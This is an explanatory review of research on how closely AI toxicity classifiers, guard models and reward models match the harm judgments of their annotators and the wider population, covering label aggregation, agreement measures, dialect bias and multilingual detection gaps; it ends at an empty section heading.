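# Do AI models' categories of harm and value match those of their annotators and of the wider population?

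## How people's judgments of harm become a model's categories

Many AI systems have to judge harm, as when a moderation tool marks a comment as toxic, a safety filter blocks a request as unsafe, or a chatbot declines to write something its developer considers abusive. The categories behind these decisions come from people, through what they have written online, the policies companies draw up, and the judgments of annotators (also called raters), whom developers pay or recruit to label examples for training or testing a model. A category here is the set of things that a person or a model treats as, for example, "toxic", "unsafe" or "fair".

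People draw these categories differently. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 US residents rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. One tweet called its target "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two raters found it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not toxic. The tweet is plainly an insult, but the raters disagreed about whether an insult of that severity counts as toxic. All five raters gave the same answer on only 15% of the comments, though the researchers had oversampled the kind of comment people disagree about.

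A model that learns from such ratings still has to give an answer. Do the categories behind that answer match those of the people who labelled its data, and do those people's categories match those of the wider population the system serves?

### The route from people to model

A language model learns most of what it knows about the use of words from general text, largely web pages, before any annotator labels an example for it. Training on this text produces the base model. Developers filter the text first, and the filters favour some people's language over others'. According to the survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), quality filters that learn from Wikipedia and similar sources tend to prefer text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters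 against harmful text, using sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one filter had caught, a widely used blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students who reviewed a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That percentage is uncertain, because there were only two reviewers and the sample leaned towards sentences on which the filters disagreed, but it is clear enough that the filters flagged too much.

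The word used for a category in the labelling instructions can change what the category covers. In a pilot before their main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a post is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". Respondents read "hateful" narrowly, as covering insults and attacks on identity. They read "toxic" most broadly, and about a tenth of them included posts that were merely off-topic or unconstructive, which nobody mentioned under "hateful".

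In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used the ratings that Kumar's team had collected to test how much the make-up of the rater pool, meaning all the annotators whose labels go into a dataset, matters. In each run of their simulation, they drew a team of 20 moderators from the respondents, let the recorded judgment of one randomly chosen member decide whether each comment stayed up, and then scored the remaining comments by each group's own toxicity ratings. When the male share of the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the proportion of the toxicity women perceived that was removed fell from 22.5% to 12%. A pool that mirrored the US population narrowed most of the gaps between groups, but it still left Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual users with the least protection, because small groups make up only a small part of a representative pool. The simulation isolates the effect of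 the pool and does not estimate what happens on any real platform, where written rules constrain moderators.

Recruiting more annotators from a group does not guarantee that a model's judgments will match theirs. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that the models agreed least with the largest demographic group in the rater pool. The gap was nearly the same across models of different designs and from different organisations, so it may come from the general training text, in which case changing the annotators would do little to close it.

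*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces disagreement in labels to the text (ambiguity, missing context), the task (instructions, rating scale, interface) and the annotators (identity, values, plain error). It cites a finding that annotators contradict their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Some of the disagreement between two annotators would therefore also appear if one person labeled the same items twice.

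Developers usually aggregate several labels into one, usually by majority vote. A comment that splits its raters three to two gets the same label as one on which all five agree, and the resulting dataset doesn't distinguish them. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) report in *Jury Learning* that a toxicity classifier that scores 0.95 against aggregated labels, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, drops to 0.73 once the labels of non-majority groups count as well. They built a system that predicts each annotator's vote separately, and asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose a "jury" from these simulated annotators. The moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifications.

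Majority voting tends to favour the larger groups of annotators. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) inferred the rules that different groups of annotators apply to unsafe content, and found that the larger groups' rules were closer to those of the majority vote. Keeping every individual label does not fully solve this, because a model that minimises its total error will still fit the largest group best. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech, to test models that predict each annotator's label separately. The gap in agreement grew wider on posts at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive.

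Developers then use the labels to train models that judge text. A guard model classifies requests or replies as safe or unsafe. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies, and developers use its scores to train another model, typically a chatbot. Both kinds compress many judgments into a single scale, and both carry over what their starting model had already learned. Guard models also differ in the lists of harms their developers wrote for them. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guard models of similar size, from Meta, Alibaba and an academic project, on the same sentences. They found only moderate agreement between Meta's model and the other two.

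A trained classifier generally returns a score, and the operator of the deployed system still has to choose the cut-off above which comments are removed. Kumar and colleagues examined Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that several news sites use. When Perspective scored content as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of their participants agreed that it was. Fitting a separate cut-off to each participant raised accuracy by 86% on average, while fitting one to each demographic group raised it by 22%. Much of the mismatch therefore came from differences in people's cut-offs, which their demographic group predicted only weakly.

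### Annotator fidelity and population match

A single accuracy figure tends to merge two measures that matter throughout this process. Annotator fidelity is how closely a model's labels match those of the people who labelled its data. Population match is how closely those labels match the judgments of the reference population, the people whose views the model is supposed to reflect, such as a country's adults or a system's users.

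Suppose that two groups judge the same item, and that group B is far more likely to find it unsafe.

| | Share calling the item unsafe | Share of rater pool | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 90% | 50% |
| Group B | 90% | 10% | 50% |

In the rater pool, 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27% call the item unsafe, so it is labeled safe in the dataset. In the population, 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 90% = 55% call it unsafe. A model that reproduces the dataset's label therefore agrees with the majority of annotators but disagrees with the majority of the population. If the model answered "unsafe" instead, it would match the population's majority view but be marked wrong on every test that uses the annotators' labels as the standard.

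Aggregating votes by majority makes the skew worse. In this pool, 27% of the individual votes on such items are "unsafe", but if five people drawn at random from the pool vote on each of many such items, a majority will vote "unsafe" only about 13% of the time.

Survey researchers' standard correction for an unrepresentative sample is to weight each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Here group A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and group B gets 0.5/0.1, or 5, which makes the weighted figure 55%. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tried this on models that detect offensive language. They simulated a population in which half the people readily see offence and half do not, trained models on pools that over-represented the second half, and then copied the first half's labels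 until the proportions matched the population.

The skewed pools worsened calibration, which is how closely the model's stated probability matches the share of people who would call a tweet offensive. Calibration got worse as the two halves moved further apart, and the copying restored it. The models' F1 score, a common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no labels, hardly differed between skewed and representative pools, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which is rarer in the data, the copying brought no improvement across the full set of tweets, but it did help on the ambiguous ones.

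Weighting has limits. A weight of 5 counts each member of group B five times, even if that annotator is careless or eccentric. Weighting also works only for characteristics that were recorded, and it requires choosing a population to match. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) collected labels for the same English posts in five countries, and the five national majorities agreed on 56.2% of them. On the rest, a model that matches one country's majority disagrees with at least one other country's.

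### Threshold, boundary and structural differences

Two parties' categories can differ in more than one way. For example, Ann ranks five comments from mildest (1) to worst (5) and flags 4 and 5 as harmful. Ben ranks them the same way but also flags comment 3. He and Ann have a threshold difference: they draw the line for "harmful" at different points, and moving one cut-off would reconcile them. Carla thinks comment 2 is the worst because it mocks a group she belongs to. She and Ann have a boundary difference: they disagree about which comments are worse, so moving a cut-off would not reconcile them.

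Language models provide a measured case of the first kind, with a complication. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the same ten questions about social media comments that human raters had answered for an existing hate-speech dataset. They analysed the answers with a model from educational testing:

log-odds of the more hateful answer = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold of the answer

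"Severity" here means a high threshold for calling a comment hateful. All nine language models had a lower threshold than the median human, so they called comments hateful more readily. The researchers also built a second scale from the language models' answers alone, and its ranking of comments correlated at 0.916 with the human one, so the models and humans seem to differ in their thresholds.

The shift was uneven, however. All nine models lowered their threshold further for comments about Muslims, and most raised it for comments about gay people. A threshold that varies by group changes which comments are judged worse than others, so part of the divergence is a boundary difference after all.

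People's judgments of toxicity can depend on whether they belong to the group a post is about. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance et al., 2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts, three from members of the group discussed and three from outsiders. The two groups of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but they rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Making outsiders uniformly stricter would therefore narrow the gap for posts about Asian people and widen it for posts about the other three groups.

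A structural difference is a difference in how parties relate categories to one another. One person may think loyalty and fairness support each other, since a loyal friend treats you fairly, while another thinks they conflict, since loyalty means favouring one's own. These two people may label a long list of insults identically but disagree about whether to report a friend's theft. To look for such differences, researchers need an account of what the categories are and how they normally fit together. They take most of their vocabulary from two theories in psychology.

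Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty as a sixth in some versions. People differ in how much weight they give each. Even if a joke about a religious ritual hurts nobody in particular, it may offend a reader who gives weight to sanctity but not one who judges mainly by care. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that annotators' moral values influence their judgments of offensiveness more strongly than geographic or cultural background does.

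Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values covers what people want from life more generally, under ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Benevolence (care for those close to you) sits next to universalism (concern for everyone), and power is opposite both. The theory predicts that someone who rates tradition highly will tend to rate conformity highly too, and stimulation low. Researchers can therefore check whether a model's ratings follow the same pattern as a population's, even where the two rate every value differently.

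### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two parties give the same label. It flatters everyone when one label is common, because two people who call nearly everything safe will agree nearly all the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two parties achieve beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

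kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. If two parties each call 30% of items harmful, by chance they would both say "harmful" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of items and both say "safe" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, for a total of 58% agreement. If they actually agree on 80% of items, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The two students in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues agreed on 85% of their decisions, but their kappa was only 0.46 because both wanted to keep most sentences, so chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. For the three guard models in that audit, kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.60.

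Kappa does not show whether two parties rank items differently or only use different cut-offs. In the worked example each party flags 30% of items, so each must flag the same number of items that the other does not, and no change of cut-off by one party will remove all the disagreements. Suppose instead that two people rank every item identically, but one flags the worst 10% and the other the worst 30%. They also agree on 80% of items, but chance agreement is now 66%, and kappa falls to 0.41, lower than in the worked example even though their rankings are identical. Finding out whether a model has learned a different category or only a different cut-off therefore requires comparing rankings as well, or using multilevel models, which estimate separately how much of the variation comes from raters, from their groups and from the items.

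It makes sense to judge a model's score against how much people agree with each other. In Suvarna and colleagues' dataset, agreement between annotators ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, depending on which group a post was about. These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that handles more than two raters. A model that scored 0.40 on this dataset would be doing about as well as a person.

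*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a formal test. It replaces one label in a panel of at least three human labels per item with a language model's label, then checks whether agreement on the panel falls. By default, the model passes if the swap raises disagreement by no more than about 10%, with an allowance for sampling error. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the pairings, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. A pass means the model does about as well as a typical member of the annotator pool. If nine-tenths of the pool belongs to group A, a model that always gives group A's label would probably pass.

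The main weakness of all these comparisons is that majority labels hide how much people disagree. An item that 27% of people call unsafe and an item that 49% call unsafe are both labelled "safe". The alternative is to keep the whole distribution of answers, called a soft label, and measure how far the model's predicted distribution is from it. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) ran a competition that scored models this way, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. In one example, four people rated on a scale from 1 to 6 how sarcastic it is to answer "hi!" with "hi". Two said 1, one said 2 and one said 3, so the soft label puts half the weight on 1 and a quarter each on 2 and 3.

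For answers without an order, such as safe and unsafe, the organisers used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each answer's share. In the example of groups A and B, the distance between the rater pool and the population is |0.27 − 0.55| + |0.73 − 0.45| = 0.56. For ordered scales they used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale. Mistaking "slightly toxic" for "extremely toxic" then adds three times as much to the distance as mistaking it for "moderately toxic", whereas both errors would add the same amount to the Manhattan distance.

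The competition also scored systems on predicting each annotator's answer, because two populations can produce the same distribution of answers even when different people give each answer. This task reflects perspectivism, the position that a dataset should preserve its annotators' separate points of view.

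## Hate-speech detectors and the people who labelled their data

When a hate-speech detector flags a harmless post, its annotators might have flagged that post too. In that case, the detector has high annotator fidelity and reproduces whatever prejudices shaped the labels. Or the detector may have failed to learn a distinction that its annotators make easily, in which case its fidelity is low. The two errors look the same to the person whose post is removed, but they need different remedies. Better labels can correct an inherited prejudice but do little for a detector that cannot interpret the language.

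Research on stereotypes and dialect in English has mostly examined whether detectors inherit prejudice from their training data, while recent comparisons in other languages have mostly found that detectors perform worse than human annotators.

### Stereotypes in the labels and in the errors

Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, tried to trace stereotypes from annotators into a detector. They published a revised version in a journal as *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023). Their classifiers are now outdated, but the study's design still shows how hard it is to trace a detector's errors back to the people who labelled its data. The design rests on the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology that people judge social groups mainly on warmth (whether they mean well) and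 competence (whether they can act on their intentions).

The researchers recruited 1,228 US adults for a survey and kept the 857 who passed checks on their understanding of a definition of hate speech. Participants used eight-point scales to rate a typical member of each of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims, women and liberals. The researchers measured warmth using ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness, and competence using only ratings of intelligence. Participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, as hate speech or not. The researchers had chosen posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

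For each extra point of competence that people perceived in a group, they gave about 3% more hate labels to posts about it. Across the full 1-to-8 scale, this compounds to about 23%. Someone who flags three of the seven posts about a group they consider very unintelligent would, on average, flag between three and four if they considered it very intelligent. Perceived warmth had no significant effect.

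Competence was more strongly associated with disagreement. The researchers report that each one-point decrease in competence was associated with about 25% higher odds of disagreeing with other participants. However, their coefficient of −0.29 means 25% lower odds for each one-point increase, or about 34% higher odds for each one-point decrease. Both versions of the paper define the disagreement score as the share of participants with whom a person *agreed*. This is probably a wording error, but if the researchers computed the score that way, the association would be reversed.

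The survey suggests that untrained people see hate more readily when it targets a group they respect. The effect on any single post is small. Because nobody manipulated the participants' stereotypes, something else, such as political views, may shape both their opinions of a group and how they label posts about it.

The researchers next analysed the expert labels in the full Gab Hate Corpus of 27,665 posts. Eighteen trained research assistants had labelled the corpus, with at least three labelling each post. The researchers had no stereotype ratings from these annotators, so they measured stereotypes in language instead. Using numerical representations of words learned from Wikipedia, they calculated how close each group's name was to a list of 192 words for competence and another of 184 words for warmth. "Man" was closest to competence and "elder" was closest to warmth. Among the 5,535 posts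 that named a group, annotators disagreed less when the group's name scored high on either list. A majority also labelled posts as hate less often when the name scored high on competence.

That second result conflicts with the survey, in which people gave *more* hate labels to posts about groups they thought competent. The researchers offer two explanations but cannot distinguish between them with these data. One is that the assistants were mostly young, educated and liberal, and had been trained to look out for the usual targets of hate. The other is that the posts about those targets may have been more hateful, because the corpus, unlike the survey, does not contain the same number of posts about every group.

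Finally, the researchers trained classifiers on a random 80% of the corpus and tested them on the rest, repeating this 100 times. The 2021 version used a single classifier, built on the language model BERT. The 2023 version added a second, built on the related model RoBERTa, and a third, a support vector machine, which is an older technique and used weighted word counts. None performed well, with average F1 scores of 48% for the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and 35% for the support vector machine.

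All three classifiers wrongly flagged more posts about groups whose names scored low on warmth and competence. With BERT, a one-point rise in the competence score was associated with 20% fewer false positives, and a one-point rise in warmth with 8% fewer. The highest raw competence score was only 0.22, so the direction of these associations is more informative than their size. BERT wrongly flagged every post that mentioned "bisexual" and 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist".

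The results for missed hate speech were inconsistent. In 2021 the researchers had reported that the classifier also missed more hate against groups stereotyped as incompetent. The support vector machine also missed more of it, but the RoBERTa classifier missed less.

These studies show that stereotypes and errors are correlated, but not that annotators cause the errors. The stereotype scores for the corpus and the classifiers come from Wikipedia, and nobody varied the annotators while holding the posts constant. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on large amounts of general text and could have picked up the associations there. The support vector machine had no pretraining but produced the same pattern of false positives, so general text cannot be the whole explanation. Prejudiced labels are another possible explanation, but so is the mix of posts. If most of the posts that mention a group are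 hateful, a classifier can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of hate even when every label is fair.

The false positives also contradict the annotators' own labels. A post counted as a false positive when the classifier flagged it but most annotators had called it harmless, so a classifier that copied its annotators perfectly would have produced none. The classifiers seem to have learned that posts about certain groups tend to be labelled hateful, and to have applied that pattern to posts the annotators had judged harmless. Hiring less prejudiced annotators would not, by itself, stop a classifier from doing this.

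### African American English, from labels to reward models

The evidence that the labels themselves are at fault is better for dialect, because an experiment changed what the annotators knew. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, began with two datasets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, labelled by crowdworkers. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, which is common among African Americans but not exclusive to them. Tweets with higher estimates were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller dataset (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). Correlations with the labels for outright hate were weak, at −0.06 and 0.14. The annotators were treating these tweets as rude rather than as attacks on a group.

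The team trained a classifier on each dataset. The one trained on the smaller dataset wrongly labelled 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94% against 88%. The annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive, so a classifier could score well by labelling nearly all of them offensive. The classifier trained on the larger dataset wrongly labelled 26% of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

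When Sap and colleagues ran the first classifier on tweets by people who had reported their own race, it was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if the author was African American. The team acknowledge that they assumed the average tweet is equally toxic whoever writes it. Comparing a matched pair of sentences avoids this assumption. Jigsaw's Perspective classifier gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English understand both as harmless.

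In the experiment, crowdworkers labelled 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweets. A second group also saw each tweet's estimated dialect, with a note that dialect can indicate the author's race. The instructions for the third group suggested thinking about the author's likely race.

| Share of tweets in African American English that workers called offensive | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
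|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend someone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offends me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same in each condition, so the extra information changed the labels. A classifier given only the text lacks that information, however closely it reproduces the original labels.

The experiment does not show which labels are right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. Researchers would have to ask people who speak the dialect to establish that the original annotators had misjudged it. That would test whether a model's categories match those of the wider population, rather than those of its annotators.

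Newer detectors show similar gaps. Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, gave text in African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of text in standard American English. Models that detect emotions have a similar problem. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best-performing models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in tweets in African American English than in other tweets, and that GPT-4o mini missed joy about four times as often.

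A dialect bias in a reward model could have wider effects than one in a detector, because developers use reward scores to train chatbots. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with two replies, one known to be better. They then used grammar and spelling rules to convert the prompts and replies into African American Language, their preferred name for the dialect. All 17 models picked the better reply less often after the conversion, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

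Some individual failures matter more than the average suggests. One model scored a refusal above a reply that supplied a PIN when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the reply with the PIN higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Both versions mean the same thing, so the reversal is almost certainly an error.

Mire and colleagues also found that every model scored replies in mainstream English above the converted replies, even when the prompt was in African American Language. This finding is weaker for two reasons. First, speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of the converted spelling at only 3 out of 5, and a reward model may give lower scores to text that reads oddly. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, the results were mixed. Six models scored mainstream English significantly higher and nine scored African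 American Language higher, many by small margins. Those texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, so they are not an ideal test either. Second, users may want replies in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) adds to the doubts about a uniform penalty against African American English. Most of the reward models it covers scored paired texts differently depending on dialect, but which dialect scored higher varied by task for every one of them. Words that occur only in African American English received *higher* scores than words that occur only in standard English. For reward models from one developer, AI2, the average gap between the dialects reversed from +0.41 in a version built on the base Llama 8B model to −0.19 in one built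 after instruction tuning. The starting model evidently matters as well as the preferences a reward model learns from. Reward models' scores can thus change with dialect when the meaning does not, but nobody can yet predict in which direction.

### Detectors that fall short of native speakers

African American English is a variety of English, the language for which developers have the most data. In other languages, a detector may misinterpret a sentence even without the influence of anyone's prejudice.

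Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that detectors both flag harmless speech and miss hateful speech because they react to words and surface form instead of what a message does. Biased labels can also produce both errors. The paper cites an earlier finding that annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

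In October 2026 they reported a comparison of five open systems in eleven languages. One was a list of offensive words and another a multilingual toxicity classifier. The other three were guard models: a small and a larger version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard, with 7 billion. The test sentences came from HateCheck and its multilingual successor, two public collections that native-speaking experts wrote or checked. Sabadin and colleagues selected two kinds of sentence:

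- Implicit hate (138 to 145 sentences per language) demeans a group without any slur, profanity or explicit insult.
- Harmless look-alikes (882 to 973 per language) resemble hate on the surface. They may name a group, quote a hateful remark in order to criticise it, or use a word that can be a slur, as in "We fought hard for queer rights."

A system could look good on one kind of sentence just by flagging very little or very much. The researchers therefore also measured the AUC, which is how often the system gives a randomly chosen hateful sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it does not depend on where the cut-off for flagging is set.

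They compared the detectors with native-speaking annotators who had labelled the same sentences when the collections were new. For these annotators they calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences that a person labels correctly. (For yes-or-no answers, balanced accuracy equals AUC.) These annotators did not label the detectors' training data, so the comparison shows how well a detector performs relative to native speakers, but not how faithfully it learned from its own annotators.

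The table gives the results for the two larger guard models in five of the languages.

| | Annotators' balanced accuracy | Qwen3Guard 8B: AUC | harmless flagged | hate missed | PolyGuard: AUC | harmless flagged | hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.84 | 26% | 9% | 0.87 | 61% | 1% |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.84 | 25% | 10% | 0.85 | 59% | 2% |
| French | 0.70 | 0.80 | 30% | 12% | 0.79 | 63% | 5% |
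| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 29% | 63% | 0.59 | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.92 | 0.54 | 20% | 77% | 0.54 | 57% | 40% |

Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 fell reliably short of the annotators, by between 6 and 55 points. The word list and the toxicity classifier performed close to chance in every language. The annotators were unusually hard to match in English, because HateCheck kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed with the intended label. Without English, 46 of the remaining 50 combinations still fell short.

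PolyGuard misses almost no implicit hate in English, but it also flags most harmless sentences that resemble it. A platform that removed everything PolyGuard flagged would take down much of the speech that counters hate. The larger Qwen3Guard flags about half as many harmless sentences but misses more hate.

#### The French exception

All three guard models matched or beat the annotators in French. In the other languages, only PolyGuard in Dutch did not fall short of them, and that case is borderline. The models are no better in French than in Spanish or Dutch, but the annotators score lower in French because they labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful. Their balanced accuracy of 0.70 implies that they still caught about 95% of the implicit hate.

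The French result depends on whose labels are used as the standard. By the labels the sentence writers intended, Qwen3Guard 8B did better than the annotators, since it flagged only 30% of the harmless sentences. It would have missed a good part of the hateful sentences if the annotators' own labels were the standard. Sabadin and colleagues describe the French sentences as contested. Each language has its own sentences rather than translations of a common set, so the cause could as easily be the wording of the French sentences as any French attitude to hate speech.

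#### What language coverage does

Coverage affects each type of system differently, and it almost entirely determines how the word list performs. The list flagged 53% of harmless sentences in English, where it has many entries, and 4% in Arabic, where it missed all the implicit hate. It flagged nothing in Hindi, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script and the test sentences are in Latin letters, as is much informal Hindi online. Across the eleven languages, the list missed less hate where it flagged more harmless sentences (a correlation of −0.91).

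The toxicity classifier recognises words in all eleven languages, but its typical scores differ between them. A typical harmless sentence scored 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a cut-off of 0.5 for every language, the classifier missed 54% of the implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese. A separate cut-off for each language would make these error rates more similar but not much lower, because the classifier barely ranks hateful sentences above harmless ones in either language.

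Official support for a language did not ensure that guard models performed well in it. PolyGuard's training data includes all eleven languages, yet its ranking in Arabic and Hindi is close to chance. Using a larger model helped little in those two languages. AUC rose from 0.55 with the small Qwen3Guard to 0.59 with the large one in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi, while the average for the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The large model's performance is therefore less even across the eleven languages than the small one's.

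Some gap between languages would appear by chance even if the model handled them all equally well. To estimate its size, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the results among the languages and recorded the gap between best and worst each time. Qwen3Guard 8B's gap in missed hate was 69 points, against 24 expected by chance, so the difference between languages is real. Its gap in wrongly flagged harmless sentences was 11 points, against 12 expected by chance, so we can't tell from it which speakers the model over-flags.

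The sentences come from templates, with only about 20 for implicit hate in each language. Developers built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company whose products detect harmful behaviour in conversations, so they have an interest in showing that detectors rely too much on words. But they used public models and sentences and released the outputs, so others can check the numbers. They did not test whether a system designed around behaviour would do better.

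### Language models as annotators in Bangla

Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) compared language models with the people who had labelled a dataset in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* They collected 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them hateful. Three graduate students sorted the comments into six categories (offensive, sexual harassment, violence, harmful, propaganda and not hateful), and the majority vote became the label. Seventeen language models then did the same task without further training. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results do not describe what current models can do.

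Agreement with the students, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from below 0.1 for the smallest Llama model to around 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B, and reached 0.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on some versions of the task. The better models' F1 scores were much lower, mostly between 0.40 and 0.48. The most likely explanation is that the models got the common labels right and the rarer ones wrong, since an F1 score averaged over six categories gives the rare ones equal weight.

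Some of these errors may have little to do with Bangla. One comment demands that a man "be beaten with shoes" and thrown out of an organisation. The students labelled it "violence", but "offensive" or "harmful" would also be easy to defend. Accuracy improved when Hasan and colleagues used fewer categories, and removing "offensive" helped most.

They concluded that no model was a "human-like" annotator, which required F1 and kappa of at least 85% and stable answers. That is a demanding standard. A kappa of 0.75 against a majority label is higher than human annotators of hate speech often reach with one another, though agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with an individual.

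The models' sensitivity to the wording of the prompt is harder to excuse. On posts in the gender category, Qwen 2.5 7B had an F1 score of 0.32 with a one-line instruction and 0.61 with an instruction of several sentences. Hasan and colleagues also told the models that they were annotators with a particular identity, such as "female" or "journalist", and counted how often the label changed when the identity was reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its label for 31% of comments when told it was "not a journalist" instead of a journalist.

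Hasan and colleagues treat every such change as bias. This is debatable for some identities, since Suvarna and colleagues found that people inside and outside a group judge posts about it differently. A low rate of change also doesn't prove that a model labels well. The smallest Llama model changed its label for only 0.6% of comments when its assigned identity switched between "female" and "not female", one of the best results in the study, but its agreement with the students was close to chance. A model that is poor at interpreting comments may well give the same label whichever identity it is assigned.

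### Why incomprehension can look like tolerance

The same problem arises on a larger scale when someone infers what speakers of a language accept from how a detector behaves in that language. Qwen3Guard 8B flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language. An auditor who looked only at wrongly flagged posts would conclude that Hindi speakers get the fairest treatment, while a researcher who assumed that the model had absorbed local norms might conclude that they tolerate more.

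The rates at which a judge flags hateful and harmless sentences show what is wrong with both conclusions. The figures below come from Sabadin and colleagues' results. The share of hateful sentences that the annotators flagged was calculated from their balanced accuracy.

| | Flags harmless look-alikes | Flags implicit hate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B in English | 26% | 91% |
| French annotators | 55% | about 95% |
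| Qwen3Guard 8B in Arabic | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B in Hindi | 20% | 23% |
| PolyGuard in Hindi | 57% | 60% |

In Hindi, Qwen3Guard flags hateful and harmless sentences at almost the same rate, while native annotators separated the same sentences with a balanced accuracy of 0.92. A tolerant reader differs from a strict one only in threshold, flagging fewer sentences of both kinds but still flagging hateful ones far more often than harmless ones. Because Qwen3Guard barely separates the two kinds, no threshold would make it agree with anyone who understands the sentences.

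A model's poor grasp of a language can be mistaken for strictness. PolyGuard flags well over half of all the Hindi sentences, and someone who saw only that figure might think the model reflects a community that is quick to take offence. The toxicity classifier missed more implicit hate in French than in any other language, even though the French annotators flagged harmless sentences more readily than annotators from any other country in the comparison.

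It makes sense to check a model's comprehension first, using sentences that native speakers largely agree about. If the model cannot rank those, its ratings of contested sentences are not evidence about anybody's values. Once a model passes this check, any remaining difference from the annotators may reflect a different view of what counts as hate, since people in different countries disagree about that.

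## What annotators are asked and what models are told to look for

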